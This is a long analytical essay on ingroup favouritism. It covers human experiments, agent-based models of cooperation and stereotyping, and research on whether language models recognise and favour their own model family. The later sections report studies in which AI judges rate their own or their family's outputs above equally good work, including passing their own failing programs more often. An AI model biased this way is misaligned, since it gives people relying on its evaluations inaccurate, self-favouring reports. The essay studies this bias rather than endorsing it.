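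Lemyre and Smith (1985) tested whether self-esteem is linked to discrimination between groups. They placed people in groups, and those who were given a chance to discriminate later reported higher self-esteem than those who were not.

Defenders of the theory also looked for favouritism that reciprocity could not explain. Simpson studied the player who moves second in a prisoner's dilemma, who already knows what the partner has done and will get no response, so nothing in the game rewards cooperation. Second movers still cooperated more with members of their own group. Yamagishi and Mifune replied that people may be protecting their reputation even then. They used a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much of a sum to give another. Dictators favoured their own group when both players knew each other's group, but the bias disappeared when the recipient did not know the dictator's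 group. If people were only trying to make their group better off, the recipient's ignorance should not have mattered.

Other results don't fit either theory neatly. Durrheim and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaertner and Insko in which men favoured their own group only when their rewards depended on others, while women favoured theirs in either case. They also cite evidence that participants readily forgive members of their own group who fail to reciprocate, which is hard to explain if favouritism depends only on reciprocity. Makimura and Yamagishi, in *On-going group interactions, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation experiment*, repeated the experiment by Karp and colleagues with groups whose members interacted with one another. Favouritism appeared even among participants whose rewards did not depend on others, and the researchers concluded that neither explanation accounted for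 their results.

It may be impossible to separate the explanations completely. Platow, Grace and Smithson found that simply putting people into groups made them feel dependent on one another. An experimenter who gives people a group label may therefore also lead them to expect reciprocity, even without meaning to. Paying everyone a fixed sum removes the actual dependence, but people may still habitually treat insiders as people whose opinion matters.

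That habit can become justified. Yamagishi argues that a "group heuristic", a tendency to treat any group as a system of mutual help, can sustain itself. Suppose insiders can see how an agent behaves, and a fraction *f* of them return cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, while the rest always defect. Then *p* = *f* and *q* = 0, so an agent gains by cooperating with insiders when *f* exceeds *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, more than a third of insiders must reciprocate. Below that level, an agent that expects insiders to reciprocate loses by cooperating with them. Above it, the group label predicts behaviour and gives members a real advantage, but only because enough of them already acted as though it did.

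### How large is the effect?

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) pooled the experiments on cooperation within and between groups. Overall, people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders by *d* = 0.32, a small to medium effect, where *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person dealing with an insider will be more cooperative than one dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism.

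Favouritism was stronger when people depended on each other. The effect was 0.42 in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each person's payoff depends on the others, and 0.19 in situations such as dictator games, where one person decides alone. Favouritism was also stronger when both sides knew each other's group, and when they chose simultaneously instead of one after the other. These differences fit the idea that people favour their own group because they expect its members to reciprocate. The 0.19 effect in dictator games fits social identity better, although concern for reputation could account for some of it, since recipients sometimes know the giver's group.

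Balliet and his colleagues also found no clear difference in favouritism between real-world groups and groups created by experimenters. This is surprising, because real-world groups have histories, interests and stereotypes that should give people more reason to favour them. It suggests that much of the favouritism comes from the label itself and from what people expect of anyone who shares it. But real-world groups vary a great deal, and the average could include strong favouritism in some and none in others.

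Their analysis also found that the gap between insiders and outsiders came from extra cooperation with insiders, not worse treatment of outsiders. In Montrey and Shultz's model, by contrast, cooperation with outsiders falls. Outgroup homogeneity may therefore be a poor explanation for much of the favouritism in these experiments. It could still matter over a longer series of interactions, where participants have time to form impressions of outsiders.

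Most minimal group experiments rule out repeated interaction by design. Dorrough and colleagues instead had members of two real groups play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, ten with partners from each group. They found no favouritism in the first round, but it increased over later rounds, as did players' expectation that members of their own group would cooperate. Durrheim and colleagues let members of minimal groups interact repeatedly and found that favouritism could rise or fall, depending on how equal the groups were at the start. A test that stops after one choice can therefore miss favouritism that develops only with experience.

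On present evidence, people do not need a real advantage to favour their own group, though they seem to favour it about twice as much when they can imagine one. Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues wrote in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (2026) that the role of expected cooperation "remains elusive".

### When labels track behaviour

Evolutionary models show that a label can also become useful among agents that have no expectations. These agents follow fixed rules and leave more copies of themselves when they do well. In a model by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), each agent has a label and a tolerance. The label is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent helps any other agent whose label differs from its own by no more than its tolerance. Helping lowers the helper's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Agents meet at random and don't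 remember each other, so reciprocity is impossible. Yet with three chances to help per generation, they helped in about 74% of encounters.

The result depends on the original model's assumption that tolerance could not fall below zero, which forced agents to help others with exactly the same label. When Roberts and Sherratt (2002) allowed agents to refuse, cooperation collapsed.

Hammond and Axelrod (2006) did allow agents to refuse to help. Their agents live on a grid, and each has one of four colours and separate rules for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and neighbours of other colours. Helping lowers an agent's chance of reproducing by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three. The colours mean nothing at first, but about three quarters of agents eventually help only their own colour, compared with the quarter expected by chance. Offspring settle next to their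 parents and usually inherit both colour and rules, so a neighbour of the same colour is likely to be a relative with the same strategy.

Cheats can exploit such labels by displaying them without helping. Biologists call this the green-beard problem, after an imagined gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Suppose a fraction *x* of the agents with a label help others who carry it, and the rest cheat. If they meet at random, a helper earns *xb* − *c* on average and a cheat earns *xb*. Cheats always earn *c* more, so they multiply until the label no longer indicates who will help.

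Helpers can survive if they meet other helpers more often than cheats do. If a helper's partner helps with probability *p* and a cheat's partner helps with probability *q*, helpers do better when (*p* − *q*)*b* > *c*. The same condition applies to direct reciprocity, but here *p* and *q* differ because of who meets whom, not how anyone responds. In Hammond and Axelrod's model, *p* is higher than *q* because families live close together. Cheats exploit helpers of their own colour, but a patch of cheats grows slowly because nobody in it helps, and helpers of another colour can take over its space.

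A cheat in these models usually has to acquire the label by mutation, but an AI agent's operator could change the name on the agent's profile. Partners would therefore need a way to check the agent's lineage.

Traulsen (2008) analysed two ways in which a label can come to affect cooperation. In one, cooperators form a group around a shared label, and defectors who adopt it can destroy the cooperation. In the other, everyone cooperates at first, and then some agents begin to defect against those who do not share their label. These agents come to dominate the unconditional cooperators because they give up nothing when they meet an outsider, yet still receive help from any outsider who cooperates with everyone. Discrimination spreads in this model because it benefits the agents who discriminate, whereas agents who merely found outsiders hard to tell apart could withdraw cooperation in the same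 way even when doing so left them worse off.

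## How can seeing outsiders as alike destroy cooperation with them?

An agent that cannot tell outsiders apart has to blame all of them when one defects. To the innocent outsiders, this looks like an unprovoked attack, and if they can't tell the agent from the rest of its group, they blame the whole group in turn. Montrey and Shultz tested this in a simulation and found that it alone was enough to make arbitrary groups stop cooperating with each other.

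### The model

The simulation has 1,000 agents on a random network that links each of them to ten neighbours. Agents play the prisoner's dilemma only with their neighbours, so they meet the same partners repeatedly. Montrey and Shultz randomly give half the agents one label and half another, and all agents can see the labels. Because the labels are random and all agents learn and choose by the same rules, a label does not predict behaviour at the start. After each round, every agent has a 1% chance of being replaced by a newcomer with a random label and no memories. Newcomers inherit nothing from agents that did well, so any favouritism must come from learning rather than selection.

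An agent counts four kinds of outcome for each partner. Let *n*<sub>CD</sub> be the number of times the agent cooperated while the partner defected, and define *n*<sub>CC</sub>, *n*<sub>DC</sub> and *n*<sub>DD</sub> in the same way, with the agent's own move first. From these counts the agent estimates how likely the partner is to cooperate if the agent cooperates (*p*) or defects (*q*):

*p* = (*n*<sub>CC</sub> + 1) / (*n*<sub>CC</sub> + *n*<sub>CD</sub> + 2)

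*q* = (*n*<sub>DC</sub> + 1) / (*n*<sub>DC</sub> + *n*<sub>DD</sub> + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from a uniform prior, so before any trades the agent treats every possible rate of cooperation as equally likely, and both estimates start at 1/2. The agent cooperates if *pb* − *c* > *qb*, and defects otherwise. One time in a hundred it does the opposite, which gives it a chance to try both moves.

The bias changes this bookkeeping in one way. An unbiased agent keeps separate counts for every partner, but a biased agent does this only for insiders and pools the counts for all members of an outgroup, as if the group were a single partner. The biased agent doesn't dislike outsiders or put extra weight on insiders' welfare, and it starts with the same expectations of both.

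### A worked example

Montrey and Shultz's default values are *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, so *p* must again exceed *q* by more than 1/3 for an agent to cooperate. At first the two are equal, so everyone defects. Each time both agents in a meeting defect, *q* falls. After four such meetings with one partner, *q* is 1/6 and the gap is exactly 1/3, still too small. After the fifth, *q* is 1/7 and the agent tries cooperating. An agent that pools five outsiders has all five meetings in a single round.

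| | One insider | Five outsiders in one record |
|---|---|---|
| **Before any trades** | *p* = *q* = 1/2: defect | *p* = *q* = 1/2: defect |
| **After one round of mutual defection** | *q* = 1/3: defect | *q* = 1/7: cooperate with all five |
| **After five rounds of mutual defection** | *q* = 1/7: cooperate | |
| **If the first attempt to cooperate fails** | *p* = 1/3: defect on that partner | *p* = 1/3: defect on all five |

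After a failed first attempt, *p* is 1/3, and the agent would cooperate only if *q* were below zero, which is impossible. It will therefore never again choose to cooperate with that partner, however often defection fails. It can recover only by cooperating by accident when the partner also cooperates. The same applies to insiders, but a failed attempt with an outsider ends five relationships instead of one.

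A successful first attempt makes the agent much more forgiving, because it raises *p* to 2/3, and one later betrayal only brings *p* back to 1/2, still well above 1/7. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether both partners start cooperating at the same time.

Two insiders usually start cooperating at the same time, because they have recorded the same meetings. Barring accidents, both reach *q* = 1/7 after the fifth meeting and cooperate in the sixth. Two agents from different groups have each pooled their dealings with a different set of outside partners, and some agents have more outside neighbours than others. An agent with seven outside neighbours reaches 1/7 after its fifth outside trade and cooperates in its sixth, but its partner in that trade may well have had only two outside trades and still be defecting. If so, the agent then defects on all seven neighbours. Any of the seven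 that had begun to cooperate now lower their estimates for the agent's whole group, and may stop cooperating with its other members, which had no part in the defection.

### What happened in the simulation

Without the bias, nearly all agents defect in the first few rounds. Cooperation then rises to about 84%, and the rate is the same with insiders and outsiders because unbiased agents ignore the labels. The remaining 16% probably comes mostly from newcomers, which defect at first, and from accidents in a pair's first few meetings.

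When agents see outsiders as alike, they begin cooperating with outsiders before they cooperate with insiders, because pooling their experience with different outsiders lets them learn more quickly that defection doesn't benefit them. Cooperation with outsiders soon collapses, but cooperation with insiders lasts once it develops.

The bias should leave cooperation within groups at about 84%, because an agent's choice towards an insider depends only on the record of that pair, which the bias does not affect. The favouritism therefore consists entirely of lost cooperation with outsiders. An unbiased agent with ten neighbours earns about 16.8 per round on average (84% of the 20 it would earn if everyone always cooperated). If five of those neighbours are outsiders and cooperation with them disappears, the agent earns about 8.4.

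When Montrey and Shultz raised the benefit of cooperation relative to its cost, cooperation increased with everyone, but mostly with outsiders, because cooperation with insiders was already near its ceiling. The worked example helps explain this. After a failed first attempt, *p* is 1/3, and the agent cooperates again only if *p* − *q* exceeds *c*/*b*, which requires *b*/*c* to be greater than 3. The default ratio is exactly 3, so the first failure is final. At *b*/*c* = 6, the agent tries again once *q* has fallen to 1/7. Montrey and Shultz describe their default benefit as moderate, but it is rather harsh for agents that learn this way.

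Adding more groups also helps. With *r* neighbours and *m* equal groups, each outsider shares its record with (*r* − 1)/*m* others on average. That is 4.5 with ten neighbours and two groups, but only about 0.5 with twenty groups, where keeping one record per group is almost the same as keeping one per partner. Having fewer neighbours helps too, if there are many groups. With only two groups, cooperation with outsiders fails even when the number of neighbours is cut from ten to three. Each outsider then shares its record with just one other on average, so very little pooling is apparently enough to destroy cooperation.

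Hartstone and Augoustinos's preliminary experiment with three groups of people suggested the same. Montrey and Shultz caution that their result about diversity applies only when groups are arbitrary. When groups have real conflicts, having more groups may not reduce favouritism.

### What the collapse requires

Cooperation can break down this way only if agents meet the same partners repeatedly and stop cooperating with those who defect. They must also see labels to know which records to pool, and cooperation must benefit them.

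The bias probably also has to exist on both sides. Montrey and Shultz gave it to every agent. If only the A agents pooled their records, a B agent that suffered an undeserved punishment would stop cooperating with the A agent responsible but keep cooperating with the others, so the damage would not spread through family A.

In the model, favouritism starts without a real advantage, since it does not depend on a reward for helping one's group, labels that predict behaviour at the outset, or selection.

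I doubt that Montrey and Shultz's model explains the minimal group experiments, though they suggest it sheds light on them. The boys in the Klee and Kandinsky groups had no dealings with one another before they divided the money, so they had no records to pool. The model predicts no favouritism at a first meeting, and more cooperation with outsiders than with insiders for the next few rounds. People might bring a habit of favouring insiders from longer dealings elsewhere, but that would be a different theory. The model better fits the experiment by Dorrough and colleagues, in which favouritism developed only with repeated play.

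### Why more data does not steady cooperation

Pooling the records of five partners gives an agent five times as much evidence as one partner's record, and a single outcome changes an estimate based on a long record very little. If an agent has cooperated successfully 50 times and never failed, *p* is 51/52, and one betrayal lowers it only to 51/53. Pooling therefore seems likely to make cooperation more stable once it starts.

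The agent's decision depends on the gap between *p* and *q*, which measures how much a partner's behaviour varies with the agent's own, and not only on how often outsiders cooperate. When outsiders also pool their observations of the agent's group, each responds to the group's overall conduct, of which the agent's own is a small part, so the gap shrinks. With enough data, the agent can learn very accurately that outsiders hardly respond to it, and then its best choice is to defect.

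Suppose the manufacturers' families are cooperating well when a new A agent joins. It starts with *p* and *q* at 1/2, so it defects on its five B partners, all of whom cooperate. Its *q* rises to 6/7. It would now need a *p* greater than 1 to cooperate, so it keeps defecting. Each of these B agents also has four honest A partners, so its *p* for family A settles near 4/5 and it keeps cooperating with all five. If the B agents had kept a separate record for the newcomer, they would have stopped cooperating with it, and it would have learned that defecting leaves it worse off.

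A long pooled record thus makes agents slow to punish, and newcomers can exploit this. As more of them arrive, the share of honest A agents falls. A B agent with *q* = 1/7 stops cooperating with the whole A family when its *p* drops below about 0.48, which happens when roughly half its A partners are cheating. If 1% of agents leave each round, newcomers make up half the population after about 70 of the simulation's 1,000 rounds.

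Montrey and Shultz attribute the collapse of cooperation to punishing the innocent. Their formulas imply that failing to punish the guilty also contributes. Neither problem depends on accidental moves, which may be why removing them made no qualitative difference to the results.

### Treating one's own move as evidence

Both partners in a trade choose at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's current move. Yet each agent treats its own move as evidence of what the other will do. If it instead treated the other's move as independent of its own, *p* would equal *q* and it would always choose to defect, against insiders as well as outsiders. Any cooperation in the simulation would then be accidental, and there would be no favouritism.

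Montrey and Shultz acknowledge that the moves are simultaneous, but reply that the agents have no reason to know this and that *p* and *q* do diverge as partners adjust to each other over many rounds. This is a fair description of simple learners. A purchasing agent that has traded with the same partner for months may well find that its good weeks coincide with the partner's, even though neither sees the other's shipment in advance. The agents learn this correlation from experience rather than assuming that their partners think as they do, so it is not decision similarity.

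Montrey and Shultz also compare their agents to those in fictitious play, a standard model in which players estimate how often an opponent makes each move and choose the best reply. The comparison is misleading here because the estimate in ordinary fictitious play does not depend on the player's own move, so players in a prisoner's dilemma always defect.

A more conventional reason to cooperate is that the partner may respond next time. Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, studied agents that cooperate for this reason. If *k* out of *n* members of a group cooperated with an agent in the previous round, the agent cooperates with any member of that group with probability *s*(*k*/*n*) + *r*. Here *r* is the agent's baseline generosity and *s* is how strongly it responds to the group's behaviour. With *r* = 0 and *s* = 1, the agent matches the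 group's average rate of cooperation.

Suppose that every manufacturer's agent treats the other family in this way, and one A agent switches from defecting on its five B partners to cooperating with them. It gives up 5 by doing so. Each B agent has now received cooperation from one more of its five A partners, so its probability of cooperating with each of them rises by 1/5 in the next round. The A agent's expected gain from its five B partners is 5 × 1/5 × 3 = 3, which is less than it gave up. The other four A agents gain 12 between them. If the B agents had kept separate records, the A agent would have received all 15. Pooling therefore gives most of the return from an agent's cooperation with outsiders to the rest of its own group. Counting only the next round, the agent makes a net gain if *n* is less than *b*/*c*, which here means fewer than three outsiders.

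Stewart and Raihani's agents also copy the strategies of others who earn more, which makes the long-run result less bleak than this calculation. Cooperative strategies can survive if their baseline generosity is less than a threshold, *ρ*. For large groups,

*ρ* ≈ ½ (*Gα*/*n*²)(*b*/*c* − 1),

where *G* is the number of groups and *α* is the rate at which agents copy members of other groups. If the rest stays fixed, doubling *n* cuts the threshold to a quarter. With *b*/*c* = 5, agents could sustain mostly cooperative relations with groups of up to about 10 members, and with *b*/*c* = 20, about 50. Even then they were often too pessimistic about whether outsiders would cooperate. A sudden fall in the benefits of cooperation could turn their view of a group sharply negative.

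Pooling can therefore weaken cooperation even when agents do not treat their own move as evidence. The 84% rate, the early spike and the speed of the collapse are specific to Montrey and Shultz's rule.

Stewart and Raihani also suggest why such a bias might exist. In their model, remembering individuals takes effort, and as that effort increases, agents judge more of their partners by group and divide them into fewer, larger groups.

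### When agents rely on reputation

Two earlier models involve indirect reciprocity, in which an agent decides whether to help another agent based on how that agent has treated third parties. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) builds outgroup homogeneity into such a model. Agents know whether each member of their own group has a good or bad reputation, but they judge every outsider by a single reputation assigned to the outsider's whole group.

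Masuda examined all 65,536 combinations of a rule for acting and a set of norms for assigning reputations, to find those that could resist both individual agents and whole groups that behaved differently. In the main analysis, 270 stable combinations had perfect cooperation within groups. Of these, 18 also had full cooperation between groups, 12 had partial cooperation and 240 had none. These counts do not establish that favouritism is the most likely outcome, because the analysis does not cover how a population would reach any of these states.

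Complete favouritism was stable only when observers applied a double standard, such as condemning an agent for refusing to help a reputable insider but not for refusing to help an equally reputable outsider. When observers applied the same norm to everyone, only full cooperation was stable, so in this model seeing outsiders as alike is not enough to cause favouritism.

A shared reputation does much less harm than a shared record, for two reasons. First, under the norms that support full cooperation, refusing to help someone with a bad reputation is not an offence. If one B agent's misconduct gives its whole family a bad reputation, an A agent can refuse to help any member of family B without damaging family A's reputation, so the refusal gives nobody a reason to retaliate. Second, each new observation replaces the old reputation, so family B recovers as soon as an observer sees one of its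 members behave well. Montrey and Shultz's agents cannot recognise a justified defection, so they count every defection alike, and they never discard the count. The cascade in their model depends on these limits as well as on the bias, so it might stop if agents could find out why a partner had defected.

Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, produced favouritism without either outgroup homogeneity or a double standard. Every agent has an individual reputation, but each group keeps its own private list of reputations. Observers occasionally make mistakes, so the lists begin to differ. Suppose an agent from group A refuses to help someone whom group A considers bad and group B considers good. Group A approves, while group B concludes that the agent has wronged a good partner. Over time, each group forms a lower opinion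 of outsiders than of its own members, even though no agent pays attention to group labels.

The size of the effect depends on the norm. Under image scoring, observers approve of anyone who helps and condemn anyone who refuses. Under both simple standing and stern judging, they accept a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation, but under stern judging they also condemn anyone who does help such a person. The table gives approximate cooperation rates from Nakamura and Masuda's formulas, assuming that observers make mistakes 1% of the time and half of all meetings are within a group.

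| Norm | Cooperation with insiders | Cooperation with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | 50% | 50% |
| **Simple standing** | 99% | 97% |
| **Stern judging** | 99% | 50% |

Something similar could happen among the manufacturers if A agents exchanged notes about trading partners with one another but not with B agents. To prevent this, the families would need to share their notes with each other. Giving every agent a clear identifier would not help, because each family would already know which agent it was judging.

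*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) modelled agents that could judge a partner individually or by a stereotype based on observing one random member of the partner's group. Reputations could be public, private or shared only within groups, and favouritism appeared only in the last case. Stereotypes could increase cooperation if they circulated more widely than individual reputations, because agreement about who was good mattered more than accuracy.

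The agents in this model stereotype insiders as readily as outsiders, so the result doesn't show whether outgroup homogeneity harms cooperation. A more worrying result is that stereotyping could spread, and be hard to displace, even where it reduced cooperation.

### Groups that form without labels

Agents can also divide into groups without labels. Gray, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *The Emergence of “Us and Them” in 80 Lines of Code*, started with identical agents and gave each pair a "closeness" of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Closeness determined how likely the two were to interact and how likely each was to cooperate. If both cooperated, their closeness rose, and if both defected, it fell. Two agents that had just cooperated also compared their opinions of everyone else, and whichever had the weaker opinion of a third agent moved it toward the other's.

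With reciprocity and this kind of gossip, populations of 50 agents reliably sorted themselves into clusters whose members cooperated with each other and defected against everyone else. Even with identical settings, the outcome ranged from one large group to mostly isolated agents. Agents that were more trusting from the start tended to form one large group, while sufficiently suspicious agents formed no groups.

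These groups benefited their members. The average payoff was 0 without reciprocity, 0.24 with reciprocity alone and 0.47 with both reciprocity and gossip. The divided agents did better than agents that never learned whom to trust, but worse than they would have under universal cooperation, which would have given 1. In Montrey and Shultz's model, by contrast, agents already cooperate with most partners before the bias is added, and the division only makes them worse off.

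A clique of A agents is therefore weak evidence of outgroup homogeneity. Reciprocity and gossip could produce cliques in the manufacturers' market too, though these would match the model families only by chance. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by hiding the family names. Favouritism like that in Montrey and Shultz should then disappear, while groups like those in Gray and colleagues should still form.

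### Do people pool blame?

Montrey and Shultz's model assumes that agents hold every outsider fully responsible for what any outsider does. *Humans reciprocate by discriminating against group peers* (Hugh-Jones, Ron and Zultan, 2018) tested whether people do something similar. The experimenters randomly divided 192 participants into teams of four, who got to know each other a little by solving puzzles over anonymous chat. Participants then played a trust game with a member of another team. The sender could pass on any part of 150 tokens, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the responder could return as much as they liked.

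Afterwards each participant divided 70 tokens between two other people. In some rounds one recipient was the partner from the trust game, and in others one of the partner's teammates. The other recipient in these rounds came from a neutral team. Everyone had a visible team colour and number, so participants knew the teammate was not the person who had treated them well or badly. They received no feedback between rounds, which gave them little reason to build a reputation.

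Senders gave about 17 tokens more to a partner who had returned everything than to one who had returned nothing. They also gave about 9 tokens more to the generous partner's teammates than to the other partner's, though this estimate is imprecise (standard error 4.5). Responders repaid their partners just as strongly, but the effect on teammates was only about 1 token. Hugh-Jones and colleagues suggest that people blame a group only for a serious breach of a norm, such as keeping entrusted money.

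People thus seem to pool blame only partially and only in some circumstances, but partial pooling could still start a cascade. If an agent in Montrey and Shultz's model gave one outsider's betrayal half weight when judging another, its *p* for the innocent outsider would fall from 1/2 to 0.4. That is low enough to stop cooperation while *q* is 1/7. The agent would try cooperating again once *q* fell below about 0.07, whereas with full pooling it never would. Every partner in the trust game came from another team, so the experiment did not test whether people also blame insiders for one another's conduct. If they do so to the same degree, the model predicts that cooperation will break down within groups as well as between them, with no favouritism towards insiders.

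## Can AI agents recognise their own lineage, and do other lineages look alike to them?

The agents in Montrey and Shultz's model see every partner's label. Real AI agents may not, and an A agent can't lump family B partners together if it doesn't know which ones they are. Someone can tell it a partner's family, or it can try to infer the family from how the partner writes.

### Being told

An operator can name the models in the system prompt, the instructions that a model reads first. A trading platform can show the model family in an agent's name or in a message header, and an agent can announce its family, as the buyer's agent did in Anthropic's Project Deal. But to sort partners into insiders and outsiders, an agent must also know its own family, and some models don't know theirs unless told.

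Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models pair the names of AI models with good and bad words. On OpenAI's public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's in 90% of pairings. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt telling it what it was, the figure was 51%. Adding a line that said it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 91%. When the line gave the rival's name instead, GPT-4o favoured the rival in more than 99% of pairings. The preference depended on the name in the prompt, not the model's lineage. If the same is true in trading, an operator who tells an A agent that it belongs to family B could change whom it favours.

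Telling a model that a text is its own can be enough to raise the score it gives. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to rate sets of story ideas from 1 to 7. Each set was labelled as the work of either the judge or "another language model", and half the labels were false. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, which averaged about 4.9, compared with about 4.5 for the others. The true source made almost no difference.

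Real model names have had weaker effects on judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the judges' preference for their own answers by about 8%. Names may have a weaker effect than the label "your own" because a judge must first recognise the name as its own. Names also carry reputations, which may counteract a judge's preference for its own answers.

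Telling a model who its partner is can also change how it plays a game. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) paired different models in a game where each could contribute up to 10 points a round to a shared pot. Some models were told that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both players were told to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less if it thought it was playing itself. When GPT-4o was told to maximise its own payoff and its partner had neutral instructions, it contributed about 2.2 points more. Most of these differences shrank to less than a point when the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the partner's name every round. The study didn't present any partner as a member of a named rival family, so it doesn't show that models favour their own family.

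### How familiar text differs from recognised text

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the likely ones, so its text consists mostly of tokens it rates as likely. A second model that started from the same weights, or learned from the same data, will assign similar probabilities, so the first model will also rate the second model's text as likely. A model can compute these probabilities for any text it reads, without any information about the author.

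Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured the probability that models from four open families assigned to text from their own family and from other families. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the model's own family and −1.38 for text from other families, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50% and 25% per token.

Finding a text probable is not the same as knowing who wrote it. To decide between families A and B, a reader needs to compare two probabilities:

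P(A | text) / P(B | text) = [P(text | A) / P(text | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

An agent from family A can get a fair estimate of P(text | A) from the probabilities its own model assigns to the text. It can only guess at P(text | B), because it doesn't have family B's weights. It needs both to tell whether the writer is from its own family, since some texts, such as a famous passage, are highly probable whichever family the writer belongs to.

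*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) asked a Llama 3.1 model whether it had written various short texts. The model gave about an 85% to 88% probability of "me" for its own news summaries and close to zero for well-known texts such as Shakespeare, although it found those highly predictable, so familiarity alone does not explain its answers. But it gave about the same probability to summaries by its own base model, the version from before the developer trained it to act as an assistant, as to its own. If this applies more widely, agents may mistake the writing of closely related models for their own.

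Instructions about style can also hide a shared lineage. When the same Llama model wrote as a librarian, its ordinary assistant persona claimed 89% of the text as its own, compared with 5% when it wrote as a pirate. Two A agents whose owners want very different styles may not recognise each other.

The ability to recognise one's own text seems to come mostly from this later training. *From Simulation to Enaction*, by G. and Lindsey (2026), measured how uncertain five assistant models were about each next token while reading answers by all five. Each model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. Llama's base model did not show this difference. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery in which a small Llama 3 assistant recognised its own writing across several tasks, while its base model did poorly.

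The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. All five models came from different families, so the experiment can't show whether a sibling's text would have the same effect as the model's own. G. and Lindsey also found that models could say when someone else had written part of their answer, but used a different internal mechanism to do so from the one that lowered their uncertainty. A model may therefore react to its own text without being able to identify it.

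### How well do models recognise themselves?

Much of the current research builds on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The study gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked each model to pick the one it had written. The other summary came from another model or a person. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could not tell its own summaries from those of either GPT model. GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from those of GPT-3.5, which belongs to the same family. This is some evidence against the idea that models readily distinguish their own family from others.

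The same experiment linked recognition to self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own output above equally good output by others. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across the trained versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Swapping the names of the summaries' authors reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one set of articles but made no clear difference on the other.

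A larger test found almost no self-recognition. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to pick the author of a text from a list of all ten. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, and random guessing would have been right 10% of the time. Between 94% and 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. When asked whether they had written a text themselves, most models were less accurate than if they had always answered no.

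This task was harder, since the models saw one text at a time instead of a pair. Panickssery and colleagues had also found that performance fell sharply with single texts. G. got much better results with single texts, but tested one model on only about 30 summaries per condition. A model's probabilities seem to contain information about authorship that the model often fails to use when asked. The reasoning that Bai and colleagues examined suggests why, since models tended to assume that good writing came from a few leading families and answered accordingly.

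### Preferring family text without recognising it

A model could still favour text from other models in its family without recognising where it came from. Awuni and colleagues tested this by having models from the four families choose between pairs of answers without being told which model wrote each one. No model judged its own answers, so a preference for its own text could not be mistaken for a preference for its family's.

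The researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, because a judge may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better. Judged only by whether they preferred their own family, Qwen judges appeared biased by 16 percentage points and Yi judges appeared unbiased, but Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When different judges were compared on the same answers, all four families received more support from their own judges than from the others, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Results for other models vary. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges.

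Familiarity accounts for much of the association between shared family and support, which fell by 61% when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for how probable each judge found the answers. The rest could reflect recognition, or aspects of familiarity that the adjustment did not capture.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the best evidence that familiarity is not the whole explanation. Models judged computer programs against tests with objectively correct results, and the study counted how often a judge passed a program that had failed. Even among the programs that were most predictable to them, judges made this mistake 1.48 times as often with their own work as with work by unrelated models. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly identified as its own, and 0.72 for its own programs that it failed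 to identify. This fits the idea that recognition causes the bias, but a judge that mistakenly rates a program as good may also be more likely to claim it. Bai and colleagues found this kind of link between quality and authorship.

Some apparent self-preference arises because a judge that gets a question wrong is also likely to have trouble judging answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and found that the judge often voted for that one as well. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

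In their unlabelled experiment, Chae and colleagues had judges rate sets of 20 story ideas that models had picked from the same list of 200, so no model's writing style was present. A simple classifier could still identify, 51% of the time, which of the ten models had picked a set. But the judges did not favour their own selections once the researchers adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was, so they either didn't detect the pattern in those selections or didn't act on it.

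Hiding the family names would therefore remove most of their effect, but perhaps not all favouritism between relatives. An agent from family A might still respond a little better to another A agent's messages because they read more like its own. But these experiments measure ratings of text, and a purchasing agent that rates a message highly won't necessarily ship better parts to its author.

### What does a family name predict?

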